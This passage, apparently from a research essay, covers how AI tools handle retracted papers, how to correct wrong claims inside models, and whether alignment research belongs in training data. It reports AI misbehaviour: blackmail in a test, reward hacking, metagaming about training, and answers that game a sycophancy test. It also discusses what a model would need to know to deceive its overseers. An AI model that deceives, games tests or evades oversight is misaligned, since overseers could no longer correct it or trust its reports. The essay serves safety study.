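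Search doesn't reliably solve this. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, described the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers to three chatbots and asked which study each came from. MIT Technology Review ran a similar test of four AI research assistants on 21 retracted papers in June 2025, according to an article excerpted by beSpacific.

| Tool | Retracted papers used | Retractions mentioned |
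|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 of 93 | 46 |
| Grok 3 | 69 of 93 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 of 93 | 0 |
| Elicit | 5 of 21 | 0 |
| Perplexity | 11 of 21 | 0 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 17 of 21 | 0 |
| Consensus | 18 of 21 | 0 |

DeepSeek's low figure isn't a sign of caution, because it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer et al., 2026) found that tools built for research did worse than general chatbots at answering questions about retracted papers. The study asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, including whether and why it had been retracted. ChatGPT 5 answered all five correctly for eight papers, the most of any tool, while none of the three research tools did so for any paper. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of these tools rely on fixed databases that their makers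 don't regularly update with new retractions.

A company can fix this problem without a better model. Consensus has since added retraction data from several sources. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?* describes a test on one well-known retracted paper. The deep research modes of OpenAI, Gemini and Perplexity all flagged the retraction, while several academic assistants summarized the paper without a warning. Most of these tests used tools from 2025, and current ones may do better, but even a very capable agent can't report a retraction if nothing it reads mentions it.

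### Waiting for the next model

The simplest way to correct a wrong record in the training channel is to wait for a model trained on newer data, but that data may still contain the old claim. *Officially corrected errors* estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training, contains about 12,200 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. In a sample of these, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection.

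Developers could check their training data against public lists of retractions and remove or label the retracted papers. Removal is probably safer. Labels helped when models read them in a prompt, but nobody has tested them on retracted papers in training data. The warnings that Slocum and colleagues put in training documents did little to counter plausible falsehoods.

### Editing a single fact

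A developer who doesn't want to wait can try mechanistic editing. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT find layers that seem to supply a fact and adjust them, for example to make a model complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium".

An edited model usually keeps the old fact. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (*One Mask to Rule Them All*, 2026) looked for a small set of parameters that many edits depend on. Switching off 4.5–15.3% of the parameters in an edited layer reversed 68–82% of edits that the researchers hadn't used to find the set. They conclude that an edit creates a strong signal that overrides the old fact. This would explain why edited models often fail to update related facts. For example, an edited model might say that M's result was withdrawn and still recommend a method that depends on it.

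The old answer can also return in ordinary use. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) found that after one update with either of two common methods, models still gave the outdated answer to 9–10% of reworded questions on one test. After repeated updates, the rate reached 17% for one model. The paper's own method lowered these figures to 1.3% and 7.7%. Later fine-tuning can also erase an edit, and *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that the model may then give a third answer. In one case, an edit changed "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and the model answered "London" after fine-tuning.

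Editing also handles questions about the past poorly. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) describes an edited model that gave the latest answer whatever date the question asked about. This is a problem when a researcher needs to know what people believed about M in 2025 to understand why they ran certain experiments.

Fine-tuning a model to change one fact can damage others. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to replace facts in four models with 2 to 31 billion parameters. They then tested facts up to five links away from the changed ones, where facts are linked if, for example, they concern the same city. Of the linked facts a model had answered correctly before the update, it got about 36% wrong afterwards. Models were most likely to get facts about widely connected subjects wrong, and changing such facts generally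 caused more errors elsewhere. Correcting a claim about a minor method like M may therefore do less damage than correcting one about reinforcement learning from human feedback. But the updates replaced true facts with false ones, and a true correction might fit better with what the model has already learned.

### Unlearning a claim

Unlearning is meant to remove a claim without replacing it. One method, gradient difference, trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely while keeping its answers to other questions. Another, negative preference optimization, treats the unwanted answers as examples of bad responses.

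Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested unlearning on 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims, with different wording in each set, then used one set for unlearning and tested the models on both. If unlearning had removed a claim, the model should fail the questions about it in both sets.

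| Model | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, before | 87.9% | 84.6% | 58.8% |
| After gradient difference | 44.6% | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 84.6% | 76.2% | 64.8% |
| After negative preference optimization | 33.1% | 12.8% | 51.1% |

OLMo mostly forgot how to answer the questions it had practiced on. Llama forgot how to answer both sets of questions, but its general knowledge also got much worse. Many of the questions offered only two to four choices, so a score of 12.8% is probably worse than guessing. The model may have learned to avoid the expected answers instead of forgetting the claims. The study tested only two small models, and larger ones may respond differently.

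*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how harmless fine-tuning on loosely related text can restore material that a model has unlearned. In one earlier study, researchers made a model unlearn business questions, and fine-tuning on subjects such as chemistry undid the unlearning.

### Training on a correction

A developer can instead train the model on documents that state the corrected result. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, then retrained them on the same sentences with a new answer. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but still answered yes when asked whether the old answer was correct, as they did for the new one.

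The new documents never stated that the old answer was wrong. For M, a developer should therefore include texts explaining that the original result came from a scoring bug, as well as texts giving the corrected result. This seems likely to help, but Davidson and colleagues didn't test it.

Corrected answers don't guarantee corrected decisions either, as Tian and Rizoiu found. After any such repair, a developer should test both what the model says about M and which experiments it proposes.

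An operator who can't retrain the model can put the correction in every agent's starting instructions, though the agents may still make plans based on the old belief.

### Tracing a claim and controlling its correction

If fifty agents retrieved the paper on M, someone can check their logs to see which ones opened it, then rerun the affected experiments. Those experiments are harder to find when an agent read a blog post that repeated the claim without linking to the paper. If the agents learned the claim in training, their logs may not contain a source for it.

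Tracing a model's belief to a document is difficult even when the training data is public. *Officially corrected errors* compared a model before and after training on a collection of legal texts, which included uncorrected ones. The model preferred the erroneous wording in 54.6% of cases before this training and 53.0% after, so the study couldn't show that the collection had caused any errors.

Who can make a correction also depends on the channel. Researchers can amend a public record they wrote, a database maintainer can flag it, and a critic can publish a rebuttal without asking either. Only the developer can correct a closed model. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, but this fixes only their own copy. Outsiders often can't check whether a developer trained on a withdrawn paper. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) proposes requiring disclosure of the training data behind AI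 systems that do science, and scoring those systems on whether they recognize retractions.

Open records are also easier to corrupt, because someone can publish a fabricated paper where agents will find it, just as the second team can publish its failed replication. A maintainer who reviews changes and keeps earlier versions can limit this risk, though review also delays genuine corrections.

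## Should alignment research be put into training data, or left for models to look up?

If a developer left alignment papers out of the training data, an automated researcher could still look them up and would get the corrected versions. It would also know less about how people test and monitor AI systems, which some researchers think would make it safer. Others want to train future models on far more alignment work than has been published. Nobody appears to have tested how well a model trained on little alignment literature would do alignment research.

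### Recording how researchers work

One early proposal is for alignment researchers to record their document edits, screens, keystrokes and meetings so that developers can train future models on the recordings. A ten-page paper can leave out years of thought, and a model trained only on the paper can learn little about how its authors worked. With an edit history, a model could practice predicting the author's next change to a half-written document. The data might also speed up alignment research more than other AI research, if other AI researchers kept no such records.

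Recordings would include dead ends that never reach a paper. They would also contain each finding in several wordings, which should help a model retain it. But if a team wrongly believed for six months that the method it was studying worked on large models, most of its drafts would repeat the mistake, and a model trained on all of them might learn the mistake better than the correction.

Recording also has drawbacks for the researchers. One estimated that an hour of work would take 10–20% longer if narrated, and a model trained on private meetings might reveal unpublished results or personal details. The recordings would be easier to protect in a restricted library, but an agent that reads a few sessions may not pick up working habits that it could learn from training on thousands.

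### The case for removal

Beren Millidge argued for the opposite policy in May 2023, in *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*. To deceive its overseers, a misaligned model would need to know that it is in training, how training works, what the overseers look for, and how to tell when testing has ended. Millidge thinks a model almost certainly couldn't work all this out from scratch, so removing the documents that explain it would be an easy precaution. The crudest version would drop machine learning papers on arXiv and all of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where researchers discuss alignment. Millidge guesses this would remove about 80% of the relevant material.

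Millidge first considers the objection that models need this literature to help with alignment research. In response, Millidge proposes pretraining a model without it, testing the model for safety, and only then fine-tuning it on alignment research under close monitoring. Some information, such as the exact tests that developers use to catch misaligned models, would stay hidden even from these research models.

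Two studies of biological data reached different results on how easily fine-tuning can restore knowledge filtered out of training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Fine-tuning on the missing virus families restored the lost performance and cost about $80 even for the largest model. But *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters, and found that the models substantially resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text.

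In both studies, easy restoration counts as a failure, whereas Millidge's plan depends on it. At the hypothetical size used earlier, the whole alignment literature would be only 100 million tokens. If models learn from alignment text as they did from the text in *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on the papers alone might not teach a model much. Rewriting the papers in varied forms would probably help.

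Millidge also suggests training on generated alignment text that is "plausible but subtly wrong" if removal harms a model's general abilities too much. This would be a bad idea for any model meant to do alignment research, because synthetic document finetuning (SDF) usually succeeds in implanting plausible technical falsehoods.

Another argument for removing today's alignment literature from training data is that it may contain confusions, and a model trained on it may have trouble thinking of anything else. But the automated alignment researchers proposed less familiar ideas when a filter required them to, so removing the literature may not be necessary to get such ideas.

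### Does text about AI change how a model behaves?

Some researchers also worry that a model trained on descriptions of misaligned AI will imitate the behavior described, a problem called self-fulfilling misalignment. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), Anthropic thinks internet text portraying AI as evil was the main reason Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test.

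Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The models differed only in what their training data contained about AI:

- The first was trained on ordinary web text.
- For the second, a list of blocked terms removed most documents about AI, which made up 9.3% of the main pretraining data.
- The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. These described AI systems in high-stakes situations, choosing a misaligned action in one model's documents and an aligned action in the other's.

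The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. They based some on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and had generated synthetic documents about similar situations. They based the rest on a textbook and generated no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
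|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples reduced misaligned choices much more than removing text about AI did. Part of the effect remained after all four models had the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples then chose the misaligned action in 9% of the article scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Post-training had narrowed the gap between them from 36 points to 25. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text after post-training, reversing the earlier result.

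Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. It lowered average scores on seven benchmarks of general ability by only two to four points. But each condition had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### How far the effect carries

Choosing between two actions in a short scenario is very different from running experiments for days. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, 2026) tested the same kind of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on 230,000 about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then had reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering, but no safety training.

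On Tice and colleagues' scenarios, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. The ranking did not hold on tests less like the training documents. On seven chat tests, both copies with extra documents did at least as well as the copy without them. On the one that measured concern for people's long-term well-being, the copy trained on misaligned examples did better than the one trained on aligned examples. On tests of the models as agents, including impossible coding tasks that tempted them to cheat, the average scores did not differ significantly.

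OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model, whichever action they described. The company tried only one kind of document and added it only after pretraining, so other versions might work better. Its results are a good reason not to expect a drop from 45% to 9% in an agent doing real research, though they don't contradict the original results.

### Research records are a small part of text about AI

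These experiments provide little evidence about whether to remove alignment research specifically. Tice and colleagues count everything from science fiction to technical safety papers as discourse about AI. Their filter removed about 46.5 billion of the 500 billion tokens in the main pretraining data. An alignment literature of 100 million tokens would be about 0.2% of the removed text. The fall from 45% to 31% could have come almost entirely from removing fiction, news and online arguments.

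Some of the synthetic documents were written as research papers, but they were about what an AI system chose to do and why. A record that M fails on large models is mostly about a measurement. It gives a mild example of bad behavior, a model that keeps agreeing with users' false beliefs, but it doesn't show an AI system considering whether to deceive anyone.

The *Alignment Pretraining* team also doesn't treat its results as a case for removing discussion of AI from training data. When a reader raised possible harms of filtering, a team member replied that they didn't expect to recommend filtering it out, because models would then understand AI much less well, which could harm both automated alignment research and the advice models give policymakers. Kyle O'Brien, a co-author, later wrote that filtering brought only a modest improvement, while adding good examples helped far more.

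Ignorance could also make a model behave worse. A model that had never read about reward hacking might be less likely to try it, but if it did try, it would have little basis for understanding why developers object or when they would allow it. It might then learn the wrong lesson from being rewarded. But Jose and Stastny suspect that models connect reward hacking to broader misalignment because of pretraining text. If so, removing that text might help. No experiment has shown which effect is larger.

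### Removing only the most sensitive information

Later proposals are much narrower than Millidge's. The simplest lets authors mark a document for exclusion from training by adding a canary string, a distinctive sequence of characters that developers can search for. It works only if authors use the string and developers respect it, and Millidge thought developers would have to filter much more than the marked documents.

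*Consider keeping your threat models private* proposes that people who think of a new way AI could go wrong tell only those who can act on it. The post acknowledges that this would leave independent researchers without the latest ideas. Keeping an idea private would also keep it out of most automated researchers' training data and the documents they can retrieve, unless someone with access supplied it.

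Developers can also filter by subject. O'Brien, Kitts and colleagues pretrained language models on data with and without information about how an AI system could subvert its overseers' defenses. In a research note from October 2026, they report that filtering greatly reduced this knowledge while the models kept their general knowledge of machine learning. Developers may also be able to remove single passages and keep the rest of a paper. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical text token by token and found that filtering worked better on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, it reduced medical ability as much as training with about 7,000 times less computing power would.

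Cam Tice (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them*, now finds it plausible that developers should filter details of specific training environments, tests and oversight methods out of training data. This position is compatible with the earlier study, which Tice led, because the proposal covers far less text. Tice is concerned about metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it is being trained or tested instead of just doing the task. Tice mentions a report that one recent model, GLM-5.3, had considered without prompting how its actions in training could shape its later behavior. The case for filtering still rests mostly on conceptual arguments, and Tice wants more experiments before making a formal recommendation.

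Sensitive information may be hard to separate from useful research. A model could learn almost nothing about how to escape oversight from the record of M's failure. But a second paper, reporting that evasive answers score well on a popular sycophancy test, would be useful both to a researcher and to a model trying to pass the test dishonestly. A filter for test details would probably remove this paper and keep the record of M's failure. An automated researcher would then know that M causes evasive answers, but not that those answers can make M look successful.

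Filtering text also doesn't guarantee a change in behavior. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied fine-tuning examples written by another model (the teacher). Dropping certain examples did not stop the trained model from confusing dates or blackmailing in a test, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts did. Pretraining may work differently, since most of its text doesn't come from a single teacher.

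A developer could also keep the text and try to change what the model learns from it. O'Brien describes an experiment in which researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AI systems that are misaligned only when a newly invented token switches on a special mode. The aim is for the model to learn about misalignment without learning it as its own normal behavior. If this works reliably, it would weaken the behavioral argument for removing research from training data, but the model would still learn how its overseers test it.

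### A model that looks the literature up

A compromise is to leave most alignment research out of training and give the model a searchable library of it. The closest evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, which found that models could still use information about biological threats when it was in their context, even though it had been filtered from their training data. The paper treats this as a weakness, because someone could get around the filter by giving the model a search tool, but an automated alignment researcher would need this ability to use the library. However, using supplied facts about biology is much easier than choosing a good experiment, so the result may not carry over to alignment research.

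With a good library, the model would keep most of the advantages of reading. It could follow the connection between M and evasive answers in either direction, cite the paper it used, and get corrections as soon as the library had them. The operator could also keep the most sensitive records in a restricted section and log each time an agent opened one.

The developer could leave the library disconnected during most of training, when knowledge of the tests might do the most harm. This would be an advantage over putting the papers in the training data, which would give the model that knowledge from the start. Some risk would remain, because an agent with access to the full library could read about its own monitoring while it worked. The developer would also have to teach the model to search well, but could do this with a library on another subject.

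If alignment research were left out of training data, the biggest problem would probably be that models wouldn't know what to look for. Agents take many of their search terms from what they already know, so a model that had never learned a term such as "sandbagging" might not search for it. It also couldn't recall M's failure while planning an experiment, and it would have less background for judging whether a paper was wrong. It would have more trouble noticing patterns across hundreds of papers because it could read only some of them at a time.

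A survey that every agent reads at the start could partly make up for this, but its omissions would matter much more than they do now, because the agents would have little knowledge of their own to help them notice what was missing.

The experiment with automated alignment researchers didn't test this compromise, because even the team without a survey or internet access ran on a model that had probably learned much of the literature in training. A proper test would need two models that differed only in whether their pretraining data included alignment research. Both would get the same library and research problems, plus problems from other fields to check that filtering hadn't made one model weaker in general.

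Such a test would be expensive. Each training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, which would cost about $50,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. Those models were too small to work as agents, so models capable of research would cost far more. A developer that already trains several large models could reduce the extra cost by leaving alignment research out of one of them.
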